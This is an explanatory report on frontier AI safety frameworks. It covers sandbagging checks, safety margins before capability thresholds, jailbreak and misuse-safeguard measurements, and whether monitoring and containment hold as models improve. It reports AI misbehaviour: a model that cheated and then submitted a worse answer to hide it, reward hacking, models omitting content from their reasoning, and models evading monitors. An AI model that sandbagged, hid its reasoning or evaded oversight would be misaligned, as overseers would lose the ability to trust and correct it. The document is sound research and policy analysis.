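A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens evidence about its conduct more directly than evidence about its ability. A model that detects a conduct test can pass by behaving well until the test ends. Detecting a hacking test doesn't help a weak model write a working exploit, unless it can find the answers, as Opus 4.6 did with the web-research benchmark. Awareness causes a false negative in a capability evaluation only if the model also deliberately underperforms.

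Anthropic looked for such sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous abilities. Another Claude model graded each one for signs of refusal, deliberate mistakes or half-hearted help, and a researcher read the 20 that scored highest. Only one showed behaviour related to sandbagging. In it, the tested model cheated to get an almost perfect answer, then submitted a worse one to look less suspicious. Its written reasoning suggests that it was hiding the cheating, not its ability. In four other cases, the model turned down a chance to cheat and submitted an honest answer that scored lower, sometimes zero.

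Finding one case in 1,000 is good evidence that Mythos did not sandbag openly. But the check relied on what the model wrote, and Anthropic's earlier work had shown that much of a model's awareness of a test never appears in its writing. A model that deliberately underperformed without writing about it could have looked like one that found the task difficult.

Developers can partly get around this by training a model on correct solutions to the kind of task it may be failing on purpose. If its score jumps after very little training, it probably had the ability all along. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work for known types of software flaw, because people can supply the solutions. The method can't draw out an ability to find types of flaw that no person has discovered, because nobody has examples to train on.

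## How much safety margin to leave before a threshold

Safeguards take months to build, so developers plan to act when a model reaches some level of ability below the capability threshold. The safety margin is the distance between that level and the threshold.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends setting thresholds in advance partly because protection against biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks can take a lot of time and money to prepare. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) add in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. But a wide margin also means restricting models that could not have done the harm.

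### Google DeepMind's early warnings

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set a numerical safety margin. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning. It would design "early warning evaluations" that a model would trigger before it came within sixfold effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical capability level.

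Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model becomes dangerous at 30 units of effective compute. A sixfold margin puts the alarm at 5 units. A test at 4.9 units doesn't set off the alarm, and the next test, after a sixfold increase in compute, comes at 29.4. The company gets its warning before the model crosses the threshold, but the model is then only 2 percent more compute away from it. A margin equal to the gap between tests ensures a warning if the tests are accurate, but it doesn't ensure any time to respond. Google DeepMind would have had to use its option to pause to get that time.

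Google DeepMind has since dropped those intervals. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), it fully assesses each new frontier model before the first outside release. It repeats the assessment for a later version of a model only if that version is materially more capable and the company believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Staff look for such improvements after each post-training run, using general benchmarks and sometimes lighter versions of the early warning tests.

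The company now calls the alarm level an alert threshold and sets it "marginally earlier" than the critical level, but does not say by how much. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. If they judge the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, they may move the alert threshold instead.

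Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which cover harm that is significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, points out that these are thresholds in their own right and not early warnings. They might still give some warning, because the tracked and critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons differ only in the size of the harm. But the review also notes that the company doesn't explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins.

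Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, the company also set testing intervals in both compute and time, like the fourfold and six-month rules in METR's template.

### What happened when models set off the alarm

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in an older set but none of the 13 in a newer one. ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was also above the alert threshold but below the critical level.

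An alert threshold is meant to flag a model when the critical level may be reached before the next assessment. Several successive models triggered this alert without reaching the critical level. The alert still served its purpose of giving early notice, since Google DeepMind deployed safeguards in the meantime. But when every new model triggers the alert, it can't show how quickly models are approaching the critical level. The newer challenges were more useful for that, because Gemini 3 Pro still failed all of them.

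Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and at first Google DeepMind couldn't rule out that it had also reached the critical level. Further analysis convinced the company that it hadn't. In September 2025, the company revised its framework, and Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that it had sharpened its definitions to focus on the threats that warrant the strictest measures. Under the revised framework, Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach even the alert threshold, although it did notably better than Deep Think on a test of planning DNA work and about as well on virology troubleshooting.

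The alert therefore stopped because Google DeepMind changed its definition of the threshold, not because its models had become weaker. The company said the new definition matched real-world harm better, which is a reasonable defence because written tests had been poor predictors of what novices could do in a laboratory. It also kept its safeguards in place, so the change did no obvious damage. Still, outsiders can't assume that an alert threshold stays a fixed distance from danger if the company can change what counts as dangerous.

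If Google DeepMind can't rule out that a model has reached the critical level itself, it treats the model as though it had, much as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

### Calculating a margin

A developer can estimate the margin it needs by adding up what could go wrong between a test that raises no alarm and the day the safeguards are ready. A convenient unit is a power of ten of effective compute, so 1 means a tenfold difference and 2 means a hundredfold difference.

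Imagine that a model falls just short of the alarm. The developer tests again after T years, sees the alarm, and needs another B years to build the safeguards. If effective compute grows by g powers of ten a year, the developer's models advance by g × (T + B) in that time. Users may later find better tools and prompts that are worth a further e, and the tests may have understated the model's ability by u. The margin M has to cover all of this:

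M = g × (T + B) + e + u

Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year, so g is 1. The developer tests every six months and needs three months to prepare safeguards. Better elicitation after release has the same effect as a fivefold increase in compute, which is 0.7 powers of ten.

For measurement error, suppose the developer's estimates are typically off by a factor of two, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.3. If the errors follow a bell curve and the developer accepts a 5 percent chance of a larger underestimate than it has allowed for, it needs an allowance of 1.645 × 0.3 = 0.49. The total is

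M = 1 × (0.5 + 0.25) + 0.7 + 0.49 = 1.94

or about 87-fold. The alarm would have to go off at roughly one eighty-seventh of the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous.

If g doubles to 2, the required margin rises to 2.69 powers of ten, or about 490-fold. A developer that had planned for the slower growth would have left only 1.94 powers of ten, and elicitation and measurement error could use up 1.19 of that. The remaining 0.75 would last only four and a half months at the new pace, so a model could cross the threshold before the next six-monthly test.

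Scheduling tests by compute rather than by calendar time makes the margin less sensitive to growth, because tests automatically become more frequent when progress speeds up. All other numbers in the table stay the same.

| When the developer tests | Margin needed if g is 1 | Margin needed if g is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | 87-fold | 490-fold |
| At every fourfold increase | 110-fold | 196-fold |
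| At every sixfold increase | 165-fold | 294-fold |

The fourfold rule is slightly worse than the calendar rule at the slower pace, when a fourfold increase takes about seven months, but much better at the faster pace. A developer that follows both rules, as in METR's template, gets the smaller margin in each column. The calendar rule also catches gains from new tools and fine-tuning, which need little extra compute.

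Google DeepMind's original sixfold margin was far smaller than any figure in the table because it covered only the interval between tests. The comparison is a little unfair, since Google DeepMind counted any ability that foreseeable fine-tuning and tools could bring out as part of the model's capability. Its tests should therefore have captured some of the elicitation gain already. The margin included no allowance for building safeguards, so the scheme depended on the promise to pause.

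A developer can leave a smaller margin if it stops advancing its models as soon as the alarm goes off or has the safeguards ready beforehand. Either one reduces B to zero and the margin from 87-fold to 49-fold. Testing every three months instead of every six would reduce the margin by the same amount.

### Where the calculation is weak

The formula works only for steady growth and has no term for a sudden jump. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits. At tenfold growth a year, seven months of growth equals 0.58 powers of ten, which is more than the allowance for measurement error.

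The formula also assumes that dangerous ability rises with effective compute. Reinforcement learning and inference-time compute have weakened that link, so two models with the same effective compute may be at very different distances from a threshold. A developer could instead measure the margin in months of progress, but would then need a reliable trend for the dangerous ability.

The most serious difficulty is choosing which test score should trigger the alarm. Nobody knows how much compute a model needs to become dangerous, so a developer can't divide that amount by 87. It has to find a score that models reach with 1/87 of the compute at which they become dangerous. That requires an accurate forecast of how test scores and the dangerous ability change with compute, and a developer with such a forecast would have little need for the margin.

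On the other hand, adding the terms in full is cautious, because it covers the case where a model falls just short of triggering the alarm, the tests underestimate its capabilities, and users later find the entire fivefold gain. All three could happen to the same model, but they usually won't.

### A model of missed crossings

Tests can also miss an ability entirely, and a fixed allowance for measurement error doesn't describe that well. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) treats detection as a matter of chance. Its model places danger on a single scale, and the main inputs are an AI system's true level of danger, the threshold level, and the sensitivity of the tests at each level. In the model, the testers' estimate is the highest level of danger they detect, so it can be too low but never too high.

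If the tests have the same sensitivity k at every level, the chance that testers still haven't noticed a crossing when the model is a distance d past the threshold is

P(missed) = e^(−k × d)

In the paper's main example, danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and models become more dangerous by one unit per time step. One set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other, and sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the paper's results. If testers notice the crossing at all, they notice it an average of half a time step late with the more sensitive tests and one and a half steps late with the less sensitive ones.

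Bova and colleagues then suppose that the evaluators run out of resources, so that sensitivity drops to 0.1 for any danger above level 6.

| Tests | Chance of never noticing if sensitivity stays constant | Chance if it drops above level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| More sensitive | Under 0.01% | 9% |
| Less sensitive | 8% | 41% |

When the threshold is in the poorly tested range, both sets of tests have a more than 80 percent chance of missing the crossing, so good tests for last year's abilities are almost no help.

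Testing can fail here through bias, where the estimated level of danger falls further and further behind the true level, or through delay, where testers notice the crossing long after it happened. With constant sensitivity, the gap between the estimated and true levels settles at about 1/k, which is half a unit for the better tests and two units for the weaker ones, but it widens once models outgrow the tests. A developer that concentrates its tests well above the threshold can eventually correct a large bias, but only after a long delay.

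The equation also implies that better tests can replace a wider margin. To have a 90 percent chance of a warning by the time a model reaches the threshold, a developer has to put the alarm ln(10)/k below it. That is 4.6 units with the weaker tests but only 1.15 with the better ones, which are four times as sensitive.

### Competition and uncertain progress

Bova and colleagues also simulated a market in which companies spend less on new tests as their models become more capable and the rewards of releasing first grow. The early tests work well for a while, and the bias shrinks, but eventually the models become too capable for those tests. A large bias then appears just past the threshold, and the chance of noticing that a model has crossed it is very low. The initial success makes this more dangerous because it could persuade people that they understand the risk.

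Bova and colleagues assumed, based on earlier models of technology races, that competition reduces spending on tests, so their simulation is not evidence that it does. The assumption is plausible, since outside evaluators often get little time with a new model. But a company might spend more on testing as the danger grows, especially if a law required it.

Uncertainty about progress also makes it hard for developers to know which level of danger to write tests for. If they test only slightly beyond current models, a sudden improvement can carry a model past all the tests, and developers forecasting from the old trend will notice the change late. Testing only at the threshold gives no warning either, because every model fails until one passes, so the results show no trend. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for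 more severe dangers. They also warn against starting late, because developers then have less time to write the tests and less information about which dangers to test for.

They chose their numbers purely for illustration and acknowledge that their assumptions probably won't hold in practice. Real abilities don't all lie on one scale, and the sensitivity of an actual set of tests is hard to work out from published results. The model also assumes there are no false alarms, so it can show why a developer might want a wider margin but not when a margin has become too wide.

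### Margins in law

The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to allow for a safety margin and to estimate when their models will reach higher risk tiers. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a developer can sign the Code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. It must then give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the Code's criteria for managing risk.

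The two duties belong together, because an estimated date makes a margin easier to check. Suppose a company expects to reach the next tier in 12 to 24 months, tests every six months, and needs three months to build safeguards. Testing and building could take up nine of the first 12 months, so the company should be ready to act within three months. If its alarm is expected to go off much later than that, either the date or the margin is wrong.

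California's SB-53 also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and it fines them up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The fines could discourage companies from setting precise margins, since a regulator can more easily show that a company broke a sixfold rule than that it failed to act "marginally earlier".

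### Acting late or restricting too early

If the margin is too small, a dangerous model can be in use or stolen before the safeguards are ready. Some of the resulting harm would be permanent, because nobody can recall stolen weights or undo an epidemic.

A margin can also be too large. At tenfold growth a year, an 87-fold margin is almost two years of progress. If nothing went wrong, a developer could spend most of that time blocking legitimate biology questions and paying for security that its models didn't yet need, while competitors with smaller margins won its customers. Repeated early alarms also make it easier to dismiss a real one. Bova and colleagues list this among the barriers to effective testing and expect it to be common when staff face a tight deadline.

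Comparing the harm of acting too late with the harm of acting too early can help set the margin. Suppose that each month of unprotected danger is R times as bad as each month of needless restriction. The expected harm is lowest when the chance of acting too late is 1/(1 + R). The 5 percent chance in the earlier example is therefore right if lateness is 19 times as bad. If it is 99 times as bad, the developer should accept only a 1 percent chance, which raises the allowance for measurement error from 0.49 to 0.70 and the whole margin from 87-fold to about 140-fold.

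A fivefold increase in the stakes thus affects the margin much less than a doubling of the growth rate, but only if the errors follow a bell curve. If very large underestimates are more common than under a bell curve, a developer worried about catastrophe needs a much wider margin, and it has too few past cases to know how much wider.

### Whether anyone can justify a margin

Stelling and colleagues doubt that companies have much basis for their current margins. They scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Without a stated tolerance, a company may be unable to show that its thresholds are in the right place, and if a threshold is wrong, any margin measured from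 it will be wrong too. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why.

These scores measure what companies have written down, so a company with careful private calculations could still score badly. But outsiders can't use private calculations to judge whether the margin is large enough. The GovAI review describes version 3.1 as an improvement overall, but similarly calls for Google DeepMind to justify its chosen levels better and rely less on internal judgement.

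Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis, because the science of AI risk is still developing. It has a good reason not to fix its safety margin, since a sixfold margin that was adequate in 2024 could be too small after progress speeds up. But if the company can adjust an alert threshold for that reason, it can also adjust one because it is inconvenient, and an outsider who sees only the new threshold can't tell which reason applied.

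The margin is only partly a guess. A company knows how often it tests and can find out how long its safeguards take to build. It can estimate growth and elicitation gains from its own past models, and check those estimates against what users later achieve. The level at which a model becomes dangerous is much closer to a guess, and calculating the other terms more precisely doesn't change that. If a company published each term separately, outsiders could at least see whether it had moved an alarm because growth had slowed, because its tests had improved, or because it had changed its mind about the danger.

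## How far safeguards against misuse can be trusted

A safety margin gives a developer time to build safeguards, but those safeguards then have to stop people who are trying to get around them. Testers can play the attacker, so there is more evidence on how well safeguards do this than on most other parts of the problem. The evidence shows that the best safeguards have become much harder to break, that the weakest are very easy to break, and that neither protects for long once someone publishes a model of similar ability.

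### The layers

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by Isabella Duan and colleagues, divides current practice into three levels. At the first, developers can change the model itself by filtering its training data or training it to refuse harmful requests. At the second, they can monitor how people use the model and restrict who gets access. At the third, governance, they test the model before release and use the results to set release conditions and design safeguards.

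Filtering removes dangerous material, such as technical texts on biological weapons, from a model's pretraining data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, who worked on a 2025 study of the method with researchers from EleutherAI, Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that even simple filtering seems to keep unsafe knowledge out, though with limitations. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights, and anyone who has them can undo the training. Some researchers have tried to delete knowledge from a trained model instead, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current methods are not robust and can damage other abilities.

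Classifiers can screen the user's request, the main model's reasoning or its answer, and block what looks dangerous. Developers can also limit access to vetted users, as Anthropic did when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. They can monitor accounts for suspicious patterns across conversations, so that they can ban a user and fix the weakness that user found.

The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes all current techniques as flawed but says that layering them can give much stronger protection. How much stronger depends on whether the layers fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusal training and two classifiers each miss one harmful request in ten. If the misses are independent, one request in a thousand gets through all three. But a request that is disguised well enough to fool the model is more likely to fool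 a classifier too. If each classifier misses half of the requests that got past the model, the share that gets through is

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025

or 25 times as many. Vetted access and account monitoring probably add more than a third classifier would, because they depend on who the user is and what that person has done before, and clever wording doesn't change either.

### What a clean test proves

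The 3/n rule for capability tests also applies to safeguards. After 1,000 trials without a failure, safeguards could still fail as often as 3,000 times in a million attempts. Showing that they fail at most once in a million attempts would take about three million trials without a failure.

Even that would cover only attempts like the ones in the test. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters who picks the attempts. In July 2026, their organisation, FAR.AI, tested each of four models with 1,000 jailbreaks chosen at random from a large pool, then with 500 that experts had put together. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked more than 75 percent of the time in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Universal jailbreaks are the most useful to a serious attacker, who has many questions and would otherwise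 need a new jailbreak for each.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random trials | In 500 expert trials | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Random trials of Gemini 3.1 Pro implied, with 95 percent confidence, that at most about 3 percent of attempts produce a universal jailbreak. Experts succeeded in 46 percent of their attempts. The 3 percent limit was right for random attempts, but attackers don't choose their attempts at random. They start with what has worked before, drop what hasn't, and learn from each other, so their attempts are neither independent nor typical of the pool the trials sampled. Running more random trials would make the 3 percent figure more precise but wouldn't bring it closer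 to the experts' success rate.

The clean results also leave room for doubt. The pool contains more than 100 million combinations, so if the random trials sampled it evenly, the 3/n rule allows for up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks against Claude Fable 5 that they missed. The experts' 500 failures make that many much less likely, because on the weaker models the experts were very good at finding the jailbreaks that the random search had found. But Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, which take more resources and are often more powerful. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that works against the best-defended systems.

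### Forecasting rare failures

A pass-or-fail trial also loses information. Models answer with some randomness, so a refused request may have had a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding or a one-in-fifty chance, and the test records the same result for both. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast failures that a small test would probably miss.

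They first estimate, for every request in the test, the probability p that the model gives the harmful answer. They convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with things like record floods, suggests that these scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. Extending the line gives a forecast for the riskiest request in a much larger number n:

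−ln p(n) = k × n^(−s)

The constants k and s come from the fitted line. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 requests succeeds one time in 1,000,000, and the riskiest of 1,000 succeeds one time in 10,000. The number of zeros in the odds has fallen by a third, from six to four, and under the formula it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in requests.

| Number of requests | Chance that the riskiest one succeeds on a single try |
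|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A developer that sent each of the 1,000 test requests once would almost certainly see only refusals. But according to the forecast, at least one of a million such requests will probably work if someone repeats it a few dozen times.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using machine-written requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86 percent of the time. Across all their settings, the forecast for the riskiest request was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Overestimating the risk is better here than underestimating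 it. They also found that the combined risk could be high even when no single request worked reliably, because small chances add up over many requests.

A tenfold error is still large enough to turn 1 in 60, in the example, into anything from 1 in 6 to 1 in 600. A developer could use an estimate that rough to detect a problem, but not to rule one out. The line is also based on only ten requests, so an unlucky sample can change its slope. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any useful answer means sampling the same request hundreds of times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the sampling needed by estimating each request's risk more efficiently.

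The experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, whereas companies handle billions of requests a day. More important, the method assumes that future requests come from the same source as the test requests, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers adapt. Their forecast would therefore have helped predict the effect of going from a thousand random attempts to a million, but not how the results of FAR.AI's experts would differ from those of its random trials.

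### Current failure rates

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. The last column below uses the biological figure to calculate the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed.

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical | Biological | At least one success in ten biological attempts |
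|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 25% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 29% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 47% |

A year earlier, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* had put skilled attackers' success rate at about 50% with ten attempts. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but the success rate against Gemini 4 Neon is close to that figure and the rates against OpenAI's models are clearly below it.

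The last column is only a guide, because real attempts aren't independent. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on a group of models, and 2.8 percent of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent 2.8 percent chance, a person who made 100 attempts would have had a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. Many of the others probably gave up early, but skill probably explains much of the difference too. An average rate therefore overstates the danger from a typical customer and understates it from a skilled attacker. The success rate also varied between models, from 0.3 to 11.4 percent.

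AISI measures how long its own experts need to get past a model's safeguards. It found a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of AISI's red team (the staff who attack models to test them), describes an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Developers had concentrated on the worst dangers, so getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. The team still broke every system it tested. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, May 2026) reported that AISI had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

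Davies also found that models' general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted jailbreaks. Safeguards therefore don't automatically improve as models become more capable. Companies have to pay for the engineering, and the hundredfold differences in FAR.AI's costs suggest that some have spent far more on it than others.

Whether seven hours is enough depends on the attacker. It would stop nearly every curious amateur, but a group that has spent months planning an attack can put in a week of expert work. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer could make that judgement explicit. The developer hires a red team with at least the resources that novice attackers would have, and records how many harmful requests the team gets answered as it spends more time. The developer can then estimate how many real attackers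 would keep going that long. The time needed for each further answer matters as much as the time to the first. If an attacker needs 30 answers and each takes seven hours, the whole project takes 210 hours, which gives the developer many chances to detect it through account monitoring. If the attacker finds a universal jailbreak that works for all 30 requests, the project may take little more than seven hours.

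A broken safeguard also does not necessarily lead to catastrophe. In the Active Site laboratory trial, novices using models with the safety filters switched off finished the core tasks no more often than people without a model. This result is less reassuring for hacking, where the model can do much of the work itself.

### How long the protection lasts

Attackers can avoid a well-protected model by using another one. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026. About five months later, the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3, which could also build complete exploits by itself, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple attacks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of Anthropic's simulated tests but did not work on protected Claude models. Anthropic was testing a competitor's model, but a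 US government centre had separately called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once a model's weights are published, the developer can't monitor private copies, ban users or recall the model. How long a closed model's safeguards matter therefore depends on how far open models lag behind it.

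*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) bases its estimate on a comparison of GLM-5.3's score on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index with the scores of earlier closed models. In July, AISI had estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had stayed about the same. Moonshot AI had published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out.

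Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and, for safety, reduced it before publishing the weights. Kimi still matched Mythos 5 on three of AISI's simulated networks. Those tests cover long attacks with many steps, so the reduction may have worked on exploit writing but left the model's other attack skills intact.

A short gap limits what even excellent safeguards can achieve. Suppose that attacks would otherwise be spread evenly over the two years after a closed model crosses a threshold, that its safeguards stop 95 percent of them, and that all attackers switch to an open model after six and a half months. The safeguards then prevent

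0.95 × 6.5/24 = 26 percent

of the attacks. Improving them from 95 to 99 percent would raise that to only 27 percent, whereas doubling the gap would raise it to 51. For this reason, Srsly Risky Biz's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June that restricting the best closed models was no longer worth much debate.

The calculation assumes that the world is just as vulnerable when the open model arrives. Supporters of restricted release reply that defenders can use the delay to prepare. Attackers who later get an equally good model can't exploit flaws that defenders have already fixed. There is some evidence that defenders did use the delay to prepare. Fasano and colleagues report that those with early access to Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

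But finding a flaw protects users only once they have installed the fix. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases. Each exploit needed only one click from the victim and cost about $1,000. Once such a model is freely available, attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. The head start therefore helps most with software that updates itself within days, and least with equipment whose owners rarely update it.

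*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people were calling "Black October". Lambert takes reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system is working, because more people are repairing software, but expects the rise in known vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. The delay of five to seven months was therefore useful, since it is better for defenders to find thousands of flaws first, but it was too short to finish the repairs.

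The argument that delay gives defenders time to prepare is much weaker for biological weapons. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes using AI to strengthen society's defences so that severe attacks stay difficult. Software can be updated within a week, but new vaccines and better disease surveillance usually take years. AISI cautions that its cybersecurity estimates can't be applied to other abilities, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average gap between open and closed models of only four months for general ability. If the gap in biology is close to that average, defenders have less time than in cybersecurity, and their measures take longer to put in place. In that case, filtering the training data is the most promising safeguard because it can still work after the weights are published, but only the open model's developer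 can apply it.

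## Whether monitoring and containment hold as models improve

When the danger comes from the model itself, such as when an agent on a hacking exercise starts attacking systems outside the exercise, developers rely on control measures, mainly monitoring and containment. The monitor is usually another AI model that reads the agent's actions and often the reasoning the agent writes before acting. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

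### The argument from shared abilities

The main worry about control measures is that they will weaken as models become dangerous enough to need them. The argument has three premises:

1. Developers can only measure how well their control measures work on models that already exist.
2. The abilities that take a model over a threshold, such as hacking and long-range planning, also help it get out of a sandbox or past a monitor.
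3. Control measures improve more slowly than those abilities do.

If all three are true, developers will have good evidence that their control measures work only while their models are too weak to need them, and not when a model crosses a threshold.

The first premise is true, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist, but it is a minor problem by itself because a developer can repeat its tests on each new model before giving it much access. The problem is bigger when an ability jumps between one model and the next, as exploit building did with Claude Mythos Preview. The developer then runs the new model's first tests inside a sandbox it has checked only against weaker models.

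Some dangerous abilities help a model defeat control measures more than others. Hacking ability helps almost automatically, because a sandbox is software and a hacking threshold measures skill at breaking software. A model that can do AI research probably also knows a good deal about how developers build monitors. Biology knowledge helps little, since knowing why a cell culture died doesn't help a model escape containment. But models rarely gain one ability at a time. Ruan and colleagues found that a few measures of general ability accounted for nearly all the variation in the scores they studied, so a model that crosses a biology threshold will usually also be a better hacker than its predecessor.

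It is harder to settle whether control measures are falling behind. The best evidence concerns the written reasoning that monitors read.

### Why written reasoning helps a monitor

Reasoning models write out their thinking, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that this gives developers an unusual chance to detect an intention to misbehave before the model acts on it. Its contributors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI.

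Models need to write down intermediate results when a task is hard enough. Nearly all leading models use an architecture called the transformer, which passes information up through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. Results can't move back down the stack, so to use a result from the top layer in further thinking, the model has to write it as a token and read it again. If a model has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation, a problem that needs 1,000 steps in sequence takes at least ten passes, and the model has to write something down at least nine times along the way. Those tokens could in principle carry a private meaning, but models learn from human text and by default use words much as people do.

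The other reason is habit. Models often write out their thinking even when they don't need to, and models that exploited flaws in their training sometimes wrote things like "Let's hack". Habit is a much weaker basis for safety, because a model that doesn't need to write out its thinking can stop doing so. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew how much of monitoring's early success came from need and how much from habit. They also left open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning.

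Written reasoning is informative partly because developers usually don't train it directly. Training that rewards only the final result gives the model no particular reason to make its reasoning look innocent, but rewarding the reasoning too could teach it to do so. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in some runs because of several misconfigurations. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system.

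*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) explains that a monitor doesn't need a full record of a model's thinking, as long as the model can't do the dangerous thinking without writing it down. Developers can partly test this by measuring how hard a problem the model can solve with no written reasoning.

### What the 2026 measurements found

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May. The findings come from AISI's pre-release tests of leading models, which it also describes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

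Models can now solve much harder problems without writing out their reasoning. AISI measured the difficulty of mathematics problems by how long a strong student would need to solve them. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, the hardest problems that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve this way would take a student more than six times as long as the hardest that any earlier model in the tests could solve. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do this over very long stretches. In simulated tests, recent models evaded a monitor with access only to their actions more often than earlier models had, but the monitor still caught nearly every attempt that required the most complex actions.

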